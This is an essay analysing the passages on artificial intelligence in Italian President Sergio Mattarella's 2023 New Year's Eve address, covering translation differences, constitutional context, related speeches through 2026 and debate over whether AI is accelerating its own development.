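# Sergio Mattarella's 2023 New Year's Eve address and what it said about artificial intelligence

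## The occasion and the structure of the speech

On 31 December 2023 Sergio Mattarella, the President of Italy, gave his ninth end-of-year message, the televised address that Italian presidents give every New Year's Eve. He spoke for 16 minutes, mostly about war, peace and the difficulties of Italian life. About two-thirds of the way through, he turned to artificial intelligence (AI). He said it was driving unstoppable progress and asked that the revolution remain human. A little later, while urging Italians to vote, he added a sentence against those who might use AI to steer public feeling.

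### The president and his message

Mattarella, a former judge of Italy's Constitutional Court, became president in February 2015, and Parliament re-elected him in January 2022. An Italian president does not govern. *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, published by the Quirinale (the president's office), sets out the division of powers. Article 87 makes the president head of state and representative of national unity, while Article 95 gives the prime minister the direction of general policy. Those who may propose laws under Article 71 include the government, any member of parliament and fifty thousand voters acting together, but not the president. He can send a law back to Parliament with his reasons, but he must sign it if both Houses pass it again. A minister must also sign the president's official acts and is responsible for them.

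The president does have some power of his own, since he appoints the prime minister and can dissolve Parliament. Curreri (2024), in *Il Presidente della Repubblica*, a set of lecture notes on constitutional law, describes him as the guarantor of constitutional balance, who has no function of political direction and works by influence. When he speaks about a technology, he can therefore name a danger or a duty, but a plan for regulating AI is up to the government and Parliament. The lack of such a plan in the speech tells us very little about whether Mattarella wanted one.

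The New Year address to citizens is a custom. The presidential messages provided for in the Constitution go to the two Houses. La Voce di New York's *Da Einaudi a Mattarella il messaggio di fine anno del Presidente* (2023) traces the custom to Luigi Einaudi, who sent the country his good wishes by radio on 31 December 1949, in 148 words, and moved to television in 1954. The early messages offered greetings and some general remarks. The addresses grew longer under Sandro Pertini, president from 1978 to 1985, and the average later settled at between 2,000 and 2,200 words. The longest, given by Oscar Luigi Scalfaro in 1997, had 4,912 words and lasted forty minutes.

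Mattarella said at the start of his fourth New Year's Eve message that the custom "is not a formal rite", Blitz Quotidiano reported. Work, young people, migration and social cohesion recur in his messages from 2015 onwards, according to a later survey by La Voce di New York, and in 2021 he told Italians that innovation should be guided, not feared. All the main channels carried the 2023 speech. He gave it standing, in front of the flags and a Christmas tree, La Voce di New York reported that night.

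### Italy in December 2023

Two wars dominated the news. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel and killed hundreds of civilians, and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza that had killed thousands more by the end of the year.

According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the European Union announced a provisional agreement on its AI Act on 9 December. The law sets obligations for AI systems according to the risk they carry. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the uses that negotiators agreed to ban, including systems that manipulate people's behaviour to get round their free will. They also agreed to class as high-risk any system used to influence elections or voters. Parliament and the Council, which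 represents the member governments, still had to adopt the text. Mattarella did not mention the Act in his speech, but his sentence on AI and public feeling raises the same concern about AI's influence on people.

Italy was due to take over the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, on 1 January 2024. Four days before the speech, ANSA (2023) reported that the foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, had named Ukraine, the Middle East and AI as three main subjects for that year. AI was therefore already on the government's agenda when Mattarella spoke. A few days after the speech, the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, also described Africa and the dangers of AI as key themes, according to Reuters' *Africa, AI to be key G7 issues for Italy, Meloni says*.

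The press also discussed AI before the speech. On 28 December the Catholic daily *Avvenire* ran a front-page editorial, *L'IA chiede umani più responsabili* (Beccalli, 2023), which called AI one of the new year's greatest sources of "risk and opportunity" and cited both the AI Act and Pope Francis's message on AI and peace. Beccalli drew on a survey of 6,003 young people in several European countries, in which young Italians and Spaniards saw less risk in AI than their German, French and British peers and knew less about it, but used it about as much. She concluded that Italy in particular needed education on the subject.

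On 15 November, the government had sent the Senate a constitutional amendment bill that would have changed Mattarella's own office. *Modifiche agli articoli 59, 88, 92 e 94 della Costituzione* (Meloni and Alberti Casellati, 2023) proposed that voters elect the prime minister directly for a five-year term and that the president lose the power to appoint senators for life. Meloni and Alberti Casellati wrote that the bill preserved the president's prerogatives as far as possible, but it would have narrowed his choice of prime minister. He would have had to offer the post to the winner of the popular vote. If that person left office, he could have offered it only to the same person or to another member of parliament who had stood on the winner's side.

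Mattarella did not mention the bill, and La Voce di New York noted the omission in the opening sentence of its report. He could have addressed it, since Scalfaro had used his message in 1994 to speak openly about his quarrel with the head of the government. But a president's task is to represent national unity, so silence on a contested bill about his own powers was probably the more natural course. In October 2026, the Giornale di Brescia column *Un premierato che resta per ora solo sulla carta* described the reform, an elected premiership, as still existing only on paper.

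### The order of the speech

The Quirinale published the Italian text of record, which is about 1,860 words long, slightly shorter than usual. The following proportions are based on a count of that text.

| Part of the speech, in order | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: alarm and "new opportunities" | 81 | 4% |
| War and peace | 520 | 28% |
| Violence in daily life, against women and online | 160 | 9% |
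| Work, pay, health care, public safety | 118 | 6% |
| Young people | 110 | 6% |
| Rights as listening | 229 | 12% |
| **First AI passage** | 105 | 6% |
| Voting and freedom | 84 | 5% |
| **Second AI passage** | 21 | 1% |
| Participation and taxes | 109 | 6% |
| Unity | 81 | 4% |
| Examples of solidarity, and good wishes | 239 | 13% |

Mattarella (2023), in *Messaggio di fine anno del Presidente della Repubblica*, began with the customary New Year hope and immediately qualified it, saying that the season offered many reasons for alarm as well as "nuove opportunità" (new opportunities). The rest of the speech covers both, starting with the reasons for alarm, which take up about half of the text.

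He started with the wars. He named Russia as the invader of Ukraine, condemned the Hamas attack as "ignoble" beyond words, and spoke of the thousands of civilian victims of Israel's response. He argued that weapons alone do not start wars, which grow out of a mentality in which individuals and peoples refuse to recognise one another as equals with the same dignity. On this view, a ceasefire is not enough, and building peace includes educating people for it. He added that governments must also want peace, above all those that began the fighting. Anticipating the charge of naivety, he said that speaking of peace was realism and that wanting it was not neutrality. He appealed to dignity again later, in the first passage on AI.

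Mattarella then turned from war to violence inside Italy. He singled out violence against women and told young people that real love has nothing to do with domination. In *Sergio Mattarella*, a report for the newspaper *il manifesto*, Carugati connects these lines with Giulia Cecchettin, a student killed by her former boyfriend that November, although Mattarella did not name her. He then spoke about online hatred and the habit of treating opponents as enemies, often with accusations that erase the distinction between true and false. He did not mention AI in this part, although online falsehood was already a common worry about it.

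Mattarella then listed everyday troubles: a lack of jobs, underpaid or unsafe work, huge gaps in pay, long waits for medical examinations, and the spread of firearms. He said young people feel out of place in a world that is weak in the face of the environmental crisis and ignores their expectations. Just past the middle of the speech, he turned to opportunity, telling his listeners that it was up to everyone to make the opportunities of scientific progress, of knowledge and of a "dimensione umana" (human dimension) prevail over the reasons for alarm. His remarks on rights, and then on AI, follow from that statement, so he introduced AI among the changes that can do people good.

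After the first AI passage, Mattarella concluded that Italians were living through an epochal change and that each of them could contribute, beginning with the vote. He said that people decide the road ahead by voting freely, not by answering a poll or being on social media. La Voce di New York read this as a barely indirect appeal to turn out for the European elections in the spring. Mattarella then said that democracy consists in the exercise of freedom, which those who hold public office must guarantee. The next sentence is the second AI passage, which describes a threat to that freedom. AI therefore appears among the dangers to self-government some eighty words after he had presented it as a force for progress.

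He then warned against resignation, and against withdrawing out of fear that the coming changes would bring only dangers. He said that taking part in community life is a right before it is a duty, and that it includes paying taxes, since evasion takes money from social security. He described unity as the strength of the Republic, by which he meant a shared attitude and not the work of "a power that imposes itself".

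He closed by citing people in whom he had seen the Republic's values that year. They included the inhabitants of Cutro, the Calabrian town near which a boat carrying migrants had sunk in February, and the young volunteers who had shovelled mud after the floods in Romagna. He also mentioned autistic young people who work at the restaurant project PizzAut, and people who run social enterprises on property the state had confiscated from the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia.

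The passages on AI total 126 words, just under 7 per cent of the text, or about a minute of speaking at an even pace. The total falls to 101 words if the first passage is counted from the sentence that introduces technology. The speech gives four times as much space to war and peace, and nearly twice as much to its closing examples. Carugati found a similar pattern by counting words, with "peace" the most common theme at 11 occurrences in 16 minutes, followed by "violence" and "war". The Italian text supports this ranking, with 11 uses of *pace*, 9 of *violenza* and 8 of *guerra* or its plural. It uses *intelligenza artificiale* twice.

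These counts come from the published text, which differed at least slightly from the spoken version. Both Carugati and La Voce di New York quote Mattarella as saying that love is not "possession", a word missing from the Quirinale's version. The length of a passage also does not establish its importance. In the first AI passage, Mattarella used one sentence to place his listeners in the middle of the great historical leap of the early third millennium, a larger claim than any he made about health care or taxes.

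### How he got from rights to AI

Mattarella led up to AI by pointing out that the Constitution uses the word *riconoscere*, to recognise, when it refers to rights. The state can only recognise what already exists, so human rights are older than the state. He also concluded that a democracy is sustained above all by the ability to listen. He did not explain the connection, but he seems to have meant that recognising a right requires noticing the person who holds it.

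Mattarella next turned to the people a democracy should listen to or notice. He spoke of those isolated by extreme fragility and used Pope Francis's phrase "culture of waste" for a society that discards them. He said that affirming rights means listening to old people who fear being a burden on their families, attending to students who cannot afford a room in the big university cities, making the equality of women and men effective, and not looking away from migrants. The first AI passage then opens with the sentence "Ma ascoltare significa, anche, saper leggere la direzione e la rapidità dei mutamenti" ("But listening also means knowing how to read the direction and speed of changes"). The next lines discuss technology, including AI.

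Mattarella's move from listening to people to "reading" technical change makes better sense as a statement about what attention has to cover than as an inference. Someone who wants to protect people's rights must also notice early what is about to alter their work and relationships, and how fast. On that reading, AI belongs with housing costs and care for the old as an issue that harms citizens when a democracy neglects it. As an inference the move is loose, because a government can listen to old people and students, but "reading" a technical change is closer to forecasting. Near the end of the speech, just before the lines on unity, Mattarella summed up what he was asking of Italians and named "ascoltare" (to listen) first.

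English readers can easily miss the connection because the Quirinale's courtesy translation, *End of Year Message from the President of the Republic, Sergio Mattarella*, replaces "listening" with "it". The sentence begins "And it also means being able to interpret the direction". Since the sentences before it describe what affirming rights means, "it" naturally refers to affirming rights, and reading change looks like one more item on that list. This version still ties AI to rights, but it omits listening as the link between them, and so loses the reason Mattarella gave for bringing AI up. The translation also changes "ma" (but), which marks a new step, to "and", and refers to the direction of "swift changes", whereas Mattarella asked his listeners to read both the speed and the direction of change.

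## What the two passages on AI say, line by line

### Technology, progress and the person

The first AI passage begins with the possible benefits of change. After telling his listeners to read the direction and speed of change, Mattarella added that the changes "possono recare effetti positivi" (can have positive effects) on people's lives. He gave no example of a benefit from AI, here or later in the speech.

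He then placed AI in a longer history. Technology, he said, "ha sempre cambiato gli assetti economici e sociali" (has always changed economic and social arrangements). Marking a change with "adesso" (now), he said that technology, "con l'intelligenza artificiale che si autoalimenta, sta generando un progresso inarrestabile" (with artificial intelligence that feeds itself, is generating unstoppable progress). The usual summary, that AI is driving unstoppable progress, is fair, but in the Italian the subject is technology, and AI is the newest stage of a very old process.

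Mattarella said this progress is "destinato" (bound) to change people's professional, social and relational habits deeply. "Abitudini" (habits) is a mild word that covers how people work and deal with one another but does not address whether they will have work at all. He then predicted that the change will be remembered as the great historical leap of the early third millennium. He placed his listeners "nel mezzo" (in the middle) of that leap, so he did not present staying out of it as an option.

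Mattarella then stated a duty: "Dobbiamo fare in modo che la rivoluzione che stiamo vivendo resti umana" (we must ensure that the revolution we are living through remains human). The word "remains" implies that the revolution is human so far and could stop being so. He did not say who "we" are, and the sentence could apply to governments and companies as well as the citizens he was addressing.

Mattarella defined a "human" revolution as one that stays within "quella tradizione di civiltà" (that tradition of civilisation) which sees the person, and the person's dignity, as a pillar it cannot give up. This human-centred standard judges a technology by how it treats people, not by whether people keep taking the decisions or whether machines replace them. A diagnosis made by a machine could therefore meet the standard, and a decision taken entirely by officials could fail it.

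He did not spell out what dignity requires of AI. The best guide is the part of the speech on war, where he contrasted equal dignity with the wish "di asservire, di sfruttare" (to subjugate, to exploit). The Constitution, which he had just cited on rights, also gives all citizens equal social dignity in Article 3, and the same article requires the Republic to remove obstacles to the full development of the human person. A use of AI that treats people as material to exploit would clearly fail this standard, but the standard is much less helpful for judging a system that benefits most people and harms a few.

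### The English versions

Two English versions of this passage differ in meaning. One is the Quirinale's courtesy translation, *End of Year Message from the President of the Republic*. The other is in a dispatch by the news agency ANSA, which quotes most of the first AI passage and none of the second.

| Italian | Literal English | Courtesy translation | ANSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| intelligenza artificiale che si autoalimenta | artificial intelligence that feeds itself | "a self-sufficient Artificial Intelligence" | "artificial intelligence feeding itself" |
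| un progresso inarrestabile | unstoppable progress | "a relentless progress" | "unstoppable progress" |
| quella tradizione di civiltà | that tradition of civilisation | "a traditional civilisation" | "that tradition of civilisation" |
| il pilastro irrinunziabile | the pillar one cannot give up | "irreplaceable pillar" | "inalienable pillar" |

ANSA's version is closer to the Italian on all four phrases. The most misleading choice in the courtesy translation is "self-sufficient", which could easily lead an English reader to conclude that Mattarella believed machines no longer needed people. Italian has a separate word for "self-sufficient", *autosufficiente*. Mattarella's verb, *autoalimentarsi*, describes a process, such as a quarrel or a spiral of debt, that keeps itself going by producing more of what sustains it. AI could feed itself in this sense and still depend on engineers, electricity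 and money.

"A traditional civilisation" is a mistranslation. The tradition in the Italian is a set of inherited ideas about the person, and a thoroughly modern society can belong to it. The English instead requires the revolution to stay within the bounds of a traditional society, which makes Mattarella sound as if he wants to protect old customs from technology.

The other two differences are smaller. "Relentless" progress does not let up, but someone might still be able to stop it, whereas *inarrestabile* means that it cannot be stopped. In a sentence about AI, "irreplaceable" suggests that no machine can take a person's place. Mattarella's adjective means that a civilisation may not renounce its respect for the person, which is close to "inalienable", as in "inalienable rights".

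ANSA's version omits the sentence on the history of technology but keeps the "it" that depends on that sentence, so AI wrongly appears to be generating the progress alone.

### "Feeds itself" in 2023 and in 2026

Even when translated correctly, the phrase can be read in two ways. Mattarella may have meant that AI helps to build AI, by writing the code for new systems or producing data to train them. Or he may have meant, more loosely, that progress in AI leads to more progress, because better systems attract more users and money, which pay for better systems. The grammar supports the first reading, because AI is what feeds itself in the sentence, but the common use of the verb and the rest of the sentence, which is about progress, support the second. He did not explain the phrase, and nothing else in the speech shows which he meant.

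The momentum reading was uncontroversial when he spoke, and evidence for AI building AI has become much stronger since. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described handing a growing share of AI development to AI. Its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It added that an AI able to design and develop its own successor without people did not yet exist and was not inevitable.

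METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The same article gives estimates of the acceleration ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October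 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Each better model could then speed up work on the next one, which is the most literal sense in which AI could feed itself.

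Figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also support this. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

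A faster pace does not by itself show that AI is the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the same forum, nostalgebraist points out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reasoning training and AI agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling might be the same effect arriving later. The objection about OpenAI is serious because the loss figures cannot show whether AI or the backlog of human research caused the speedup. On Anthropic, METR's researchers had internal evidence that outside critics lack, and they still thought AI was the main reason for the current pace.

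By late 2026, "feeds itself" was a reasonable description of how at least one leading company worked. "Self-sufficient" was still wrong. Chan and Huamani reported METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. This doesn't show that Mattarella predicted these developments, since he may only have meant that AI had momentum.

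### Who steers public feeling

The second AI passage continues Mattarella's point that democracy is the exercise of freedom, which public officials must guarantee. He described that freedom as independent of improper control ("abusivi controlli") by managers of AI or of power ("gestori di intelligenza artificiale o di potere") who might claim to steer public feeling ("il pubblico sentimento").

Here Mattarella names the people in charge of AI as a threat to democracy. "Chi" means "those who", and these people manage AI much as others manage power. In the first AI passage, by contrast, AI feeds itself and no operator appears.

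He also objects that they have no right to do this. Italians call a building *abusivo* when it was built without permission, so "abusivi controlli" suggests control without authority more than cruelty. *Pretendere* means to claim or presume, often without good grounds. Together the two words describe people who take on a role in public life that nobody gave them. The courtesy translation's "abusive control" loses some of this meaning. Its phrase "by managing artificial intelligence or power" also makes AI the explicit means of directing public sentiment. The Italian identifies these people as those who manage AI, and the listener has to infer that they would use it.

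The words "o di potere" (or of power) extend the warning beyond technology companies and can cover a media owner, a party leader or a minister. This creates a difficulty that Mattarella did not address, because the public officials he had just asked to guarantee freedom also manage power. He had already offered the vote as the safeguard, as opposed to polls and social media, which measure or express public feeling. But people vote partly on what they feel, so whoever steers public feeling can also influence the vote. Mattarella did not say how this steering would work or how officials should prevent it.

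He immediately reassured his listeners, telling them not to withdraw into themselves for fear that the "impetuose novità" (impetuous novelties) ahead would bring "soltanto pericoli" (only dangers). By saying "soltanto", he conceded that there would be some. He presented the steering of public feeling as a reason to take part in public life, not as a reason to reject the technology.

### What is left to decide

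Mattarella applied "unstoppable" to progress and "human" to the revolution, so his claim is that technology will keep advancing but citizens can still choose its direction and the kind of society it produces. He had put the point more directly on 20 December in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, when he spoke of reading change "per orientarlo" (in order to steer it). He uses the same verb, *orientare*, in the second AI passage, where the managers of AI claim to steer the public.

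The means Mattarella offered on New Year's Eve were values, solidarity and active participation in civic life, "a partire dall'esercizio del diritto di voto" (beginning with the exercise of the right to vote). He later called participation "un diritto al futuro" (a right to the future) and a right to build that future.

This is consistent, but it relies heavily on voting. Italians elect a parliament for up to five years, while the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI took about one year. They also have no vote over companies in California. An Italian government can regulate how people use AI in Italy and press for common rules abroad, which gives voters some influence over the direction of change but very little over its speed. Mattarella asked his listeners to read both the direction and the speed, but the duty he gave them concerns only what kind of revolution it will be.

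"Unstoppable" may also be too strong. Pachocki proposed that AI developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". People who make such proposals believe that they can control the pace. But METR found Anthropic's progress doubling while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. Mattarella's adjective describes what had happened by the end of 2026 fairly well, but as a claim about what people can do, it goes further than he needed and risks encouraging the resignation he warned against a minute later.

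### What he left out

Mattarella did not call for regulation of AI or mention any Italian or European law on it. He named no company, and his most specific term was "gestori". He spoke of missing and underpaid work, and separately of AI changing professional habits, but he never said that AI might eliminate jobs. He called weapons "sempre più letali" (ever more lethal) without mentioning AI in weapons or in war. In a speech on 20 December he had discussed rules, jobs and the power of a few large firms, though not military AI, so he chose to leave those three topics out when he addressed a general audience eleven days later.

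Mattarella also didn't mention the possibility that AI might escape human control. His closest phrase was "feeds itself," which the courtesy translation renders as "self-sufficient," a term closer to that idea than the original. In the Italian, the phrase leads to a remark about changing habits, and he accused only human beings of wanting improper control.

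## The fuller argument in his other speeches

### To the institutions, 20 December 2023

In a speech eleven days before the televised message, Mattarella covered much of what the message left out. At the yearly exchange of Christmas greetings at the Quirinale, he told ministers and representatives of political parties and civil society that history had reached a "tornante" (a hairpin bend). He said new technology and changes in finance could together cause far more upheaval than the first industrial revolution, because the present revolution is deeper, faster and global.

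Here he gave examples of the benefits, including the use of AI and greater computing power to diagnose illness and to treat diseases that had seemed incurable. He also saw great potential for new technologies in general, not just AI, in energy, farming, sustainable development and the fight against hunger.

On work, he cited unnamed recent studies predicting that generative AI could at least partly automate a large share of existing jobs. He said automation would certainly create jobs too, but their number and level were "assolutamente imprevedibile" (absolutely unpredictable). He did not think this was a reason to refuse the technology. Workers in shrinking sectors would need retraining and new jobs, though he didn't say who should provide them.

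He spent longer on the power of a few large multinationals. He said that they in practice run the most advanced technologies and hold huge amounts of personal data, some of it obtained by trickery, and that they can influence markets, including what they call the market of politics. He conceded that the dominant firms would probably always be large, because very few organisations have the skills, data, infrastructure and money the work requires. If that is right, competition will do little to protect citizens, and the law has to protect them. He therefore asked for rules, which he distinguished from obstacles, to stop a few groups from shaping everyone's life and democracy.

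He then turned to deception. People could already alter statements and videos by isolating sentences or by "rimontando abusivamente" (improperly re-editing) the footage, and with AI they could produce whole scenes that were credible but entirely false. He feared that people would live in "dimensioni parallele" (parallel dimensions), unable to tell truth from manipulation, and that they would lose their capacity for critical thought and with it the freedom on which everyone's rights rest. This largely explains the second AI passage in the New Year's Eve address, where he did not say how anyone would steer public feeling. Personal data and convincing fakes are two plausible means. He later used the adjective related to "abusivamente" in that address, when he spoke of "abusivi controlli".

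Mattarella called for regulation of what ANSA takes to be the distorted use of technology. In ANSA's English version, he said this phenomenon "must be regulated, necessarily and urgently". ANSA's reading fits the order of the speech, so his most urgent words concern deception, not every use of AI. He added that the companies' size and influence made regulation difficult, and that they had already presumed to dictate rules instead of obeying them. Their power was also his reason for wanting rules. He wanted action above the national level, and said the EU's recent initiative on AI, on which negotiators had just reached a deal, was going in the right direction on privacy and freedom. He also called Italy's coming G7 presidency an opportunity to make progress on regulation.

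He also asked his audience to think of George Orwell's *1984* and imagine how a twentieth-century dictatorship could have misused these tools. Until then he had described companies as the danger, but here it is a government. The example helps explain why he added "or of power" when he mentioned the managers of AI in the televised message. It also complicates his case for regulation, since a state that gains control over AI companies could misuse it. He did not address this on 20 December, beyond insisting that decisions affecting social life and freedom belong to democratic, representative institutions.

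### The Pope's message and Mattarella's reply

The Catholic Church marks a World Day of Peace every 1 January, and Pope Francis devoted his message for 2024 to AI. The Vatican released it on 14 December, six days before Mattarella spoke to the institutions. In *Intelligenza artificiale e pace*, Francesco (2023) welcomed the achievements of science but argued that technology is never neutral, because its makers' values and interests shape it. He preferred to speak of "forms" of intelligence, in the plural, since each system can imitate only some human functions. He therefore saw no reason to assume that AI would benefit humanity. He wrote that human dignity and fraternity should be the criteria for judging new technologies before anyone uses them. He did not think it enough to presume that designers would act ethically, and wanted new or strengthened bodies to examine the ethical questions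 and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it.

The Pope's worries included disinformation, surveillance, election interference and job losses. He also worried about automated decisions on mortgages, asylum and whether a convicted person is likely to reoffend. He gave particular attention to autonomous weapons, which in his view can never be morally responsible and so need meaningful human supervision. He asked the world's nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

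Mattarella replied on 1 January 2024, the day after the televised message. In *Message to celebrate the 57th World Day of Peace*, he wrote that society still greatly underestimated AI's impact and had only recently begun to debate it publicly. He accepted that AI could bring prosperity in many fields, but warned that systems controlled by "just a handful of people" could increase inequality, marginalise more people and weaken communities.

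He had discussed weapons on television without mentioning AI. In writing, he also warned that people could use AI to devise more destructive weapons and to fuel hatred, and said its shadow already lay over the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He did not address the Pope's point about supervising autonomous weapons.

In the letter, Mattarella also explained more fully than in the televised message why the person matters. He based human dignity partly on the unique character of human beings within Creation, and wrote that conscience enlightens human intelligence but not artificial intelligence. He added that intelligence and conscience together give people a unique creative capacity in scientific research. The claims about conscience and creativity are separate, because a machine that made important discoveries would count against the claim about creativity without showing that the machine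 had a conscience.

In the letter, Mattarella mainly called for global governance to ensure that technology "serves and is controlled by human beings, not the other way round". He did not say this in his New Year's Eve address, where he asked that the revolution remain human, a broader and vaguer standard, and warned about other people controlling the public. He also did not explicitly endorse a binding treaty. He said he fully supported the Pope's call to humanise the new technologies so that they serve the common good, but "global governance mechanisms" could mean a treaty or something much looser.

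### The three texts compared

| | Speech to institutions, 20 December | Televised message, 31 December | Letter to the Pope, 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Diagnosis and treatment; new technologies in energy, farming and fighting hunger | "Positive effects" on people's lives, without examples | Prosperity in many fields |
| **Risks** | Automation of jobs, a few powerful multinationals, fakes, loss of shared truth, use by a dictatorship | Improper control by people who claim to steer public feeling | Inequality, exclusion, more destructive weapons, hatred |
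| **Who must act** | Politics and democratic institutions, the EU, the G7 | Everyone, especially voters; public officials as guarantors of freedom | The international community, with Italy working through the G7 |
| **What should be done** | Regulate, and retrain workers | Keep the revolution human, vote and take part in public life | Open a public debate and create global governance so that technology serves people and they control it |

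The three texts are consistent, and in all of them Mattarella expresses the fear that a small group will use AI to gain power over everyone else. They differ mostly in what he asked for. He may have asked each audience for something it could do. Ministers and members of parliament can make rules, citizens can vote, and a pope can press governments around the world to cooperate.

His treatment of tax supports this reading. Speaking to officials on 20 December, he discussed it as a matter of policy, criticising countries that had failed to apply an agreed global minimum tax and multinationals that book their income in tax havens. In his televised address to citizens, he mentioned only tax evasion, which he presented as a failure of the civic duty to contribute to the community.

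The television audience explains why Mattarella left out regulation better than why he left out jobs or medicine. Viewers don't write regulations, but many have jobs they could lose, and a medical example would have suited them at least as well as it suited officials. Perhaps he left jobs out to avoid frightening people, since he told viewers a few lines later not to withdraw out of fear. Lack of time alone may also explain it. The Pope's message, which discussed inequality and weapons, probably influenced the subjects Mattarella chose for his letter in reply.

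### The end-of-year messages before and after

Mattarella did not name AI in the televised messages of 2022, 2024 or 2025. In a passage on "trasformazione digitale" (digital transformation), he said in 2022 that digital technologies had already changed people's lives and habits ("abitudini"), and called for a digital culture that protects citizens' freedoms (Quirinale, 2022). A year later he used "abitudini" again for what AI was bound to change. Mattarella (2024) credited new technologies with opening up cures for diseases once thought incurable, but contrasted this with long waiting lists for medical tests. Mattarella (2025) mentioned "rivoluzioni tecnologiche" (technological revolutions) only in a list of global forces that also included climate and pandemics.

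Of these four messages, only the one from 2023 names AI. Mattarella gave seven others before 2022, so this does not show that it was the first of his presidency to do so.

Mattarella did raise AI when he addressed the institutions in both later Decembers. On 17 December 2024, he told young people that digital technologies and AI offered extraordinary possibilities, provided "che non perdiamo la misura della nostra umanità" (that we do not lose the measure of our humanity). He again warned about technological power and data in very few hands, and called democratic institutions the only barrier against "usurpatori di sovranità" (usurpers of sovereignty). He also cited the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people need freedom to stop the state from abusing its power and need the state to stop people from abusing their freedom. This is the closest he came to answering the difficulty that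 his Orwell example had raised a year earlier.

On 19 December 2025, Mattarella discussed the very high energy demands of AI systems and said Europe seemed to have fallen behind in the field. He thought the EU countries together had the resources to build their own AI model, one that was original, transparent, secure and attentive to rights. In 2023 he had spoken of Europe only as regulating AI, but by 2025 he wanted it to develop the technology too.

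### The Marseille speech

The official text of Mattarella's February 2025 speech in Marseille, *L'ordine internazionale tra regole, cooperazione, competizione e nuovi espansionismi* (Mattarella, 2025), is about the international order and does not mention AI. La Voce di New York nevertheless presents the speech as another of his major statements on AI, reporting that he said the technological revolution must remain human, warned about manipulated videos, called for retraining workers and welcomed the EU's work on AI.

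The points on videos, retraining and the EU come from the speech of 20 December 2023, and the line about remaining human is a loose paraphrase of the televised message. La Voce di New York begins by noting that Mattarella had discussed AI on several occasions, but then does not separate them. It accurately reports his criticism of "neo-feudatari del Terzo millennio" (neo-feudal lords of the third millennium), whom he compared to corsairs seeking control over parts of cyberspace and outer space and called almost usurpers of democratic sovereignty. He had made a similar complaint about technology companies before, which makes the remark relevant to AI, but he did not apply it to AI that day.

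### Venice and the autumn of 2026

Mattarella later discussed AI in most detail in Venice on 17 June 2026, at a symposium of the Cotec foundations, which promote innovation in Italy, Spain and Portugal. In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, he argued that earlier technological revolutions had mainly affected manual and repetitive work, while AI affects writing, analysis, design and decision-making. He mentioned possible job losses but spoke more about inequality. He said AI helps those who already have capital, energy, infrastructure, data and skills advance faster, so the gap between them and everyone else could widen, both within countries and between them.

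His sharpest words concerned what Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mattarella* translates as "a very small number of private entities". He said they had entered fields that belonged to states and international organisations, starting with space, and had become powerful enough to claim that they could ignore or even overturn every rule. He called this a clear question of sovereignty. He quoted a medieval legal maxim that everyone is king in his own house, and added that this gives nobody such power in other people's houses or in common spaces. In 2023 he had asked for guarantees while accepting that the dominant firms would probably be large, a concession he did not repeat in Venice.

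He also said that 99 per cent of the world's population were passive users of the new technologies, a trend he wanted to reverse urgently. He gave no source for the figure, which is best read as a way of saying that very few people understand or can change how these systems work. By then the AI Act was law and the Italian Parliament had passed a government bill on AI as Law 132/2025. Mattarella asked the EU to move from making rules to applying them, and told its governments to stop being timid. He also cited *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on work as a place of expression and relationships as well as a way to earn a living.

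Mattarella returned to AI several times that autumn, and his wording became darker. Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026) reports that in a birthday letter to Leo XIV on 14 September, he wrote of the risks that new technologies pose to the central place of human beings. The next day, he met a delegation of the World Jurist Association and called for restoring authority over private giants of "smisurata potenza finanziaria e tecnologica" (immeasurable financial and technological power), according to il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026). Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale Mattarella* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, adds that he wanted to hand the future to new generations and not to machines that could take it from them.

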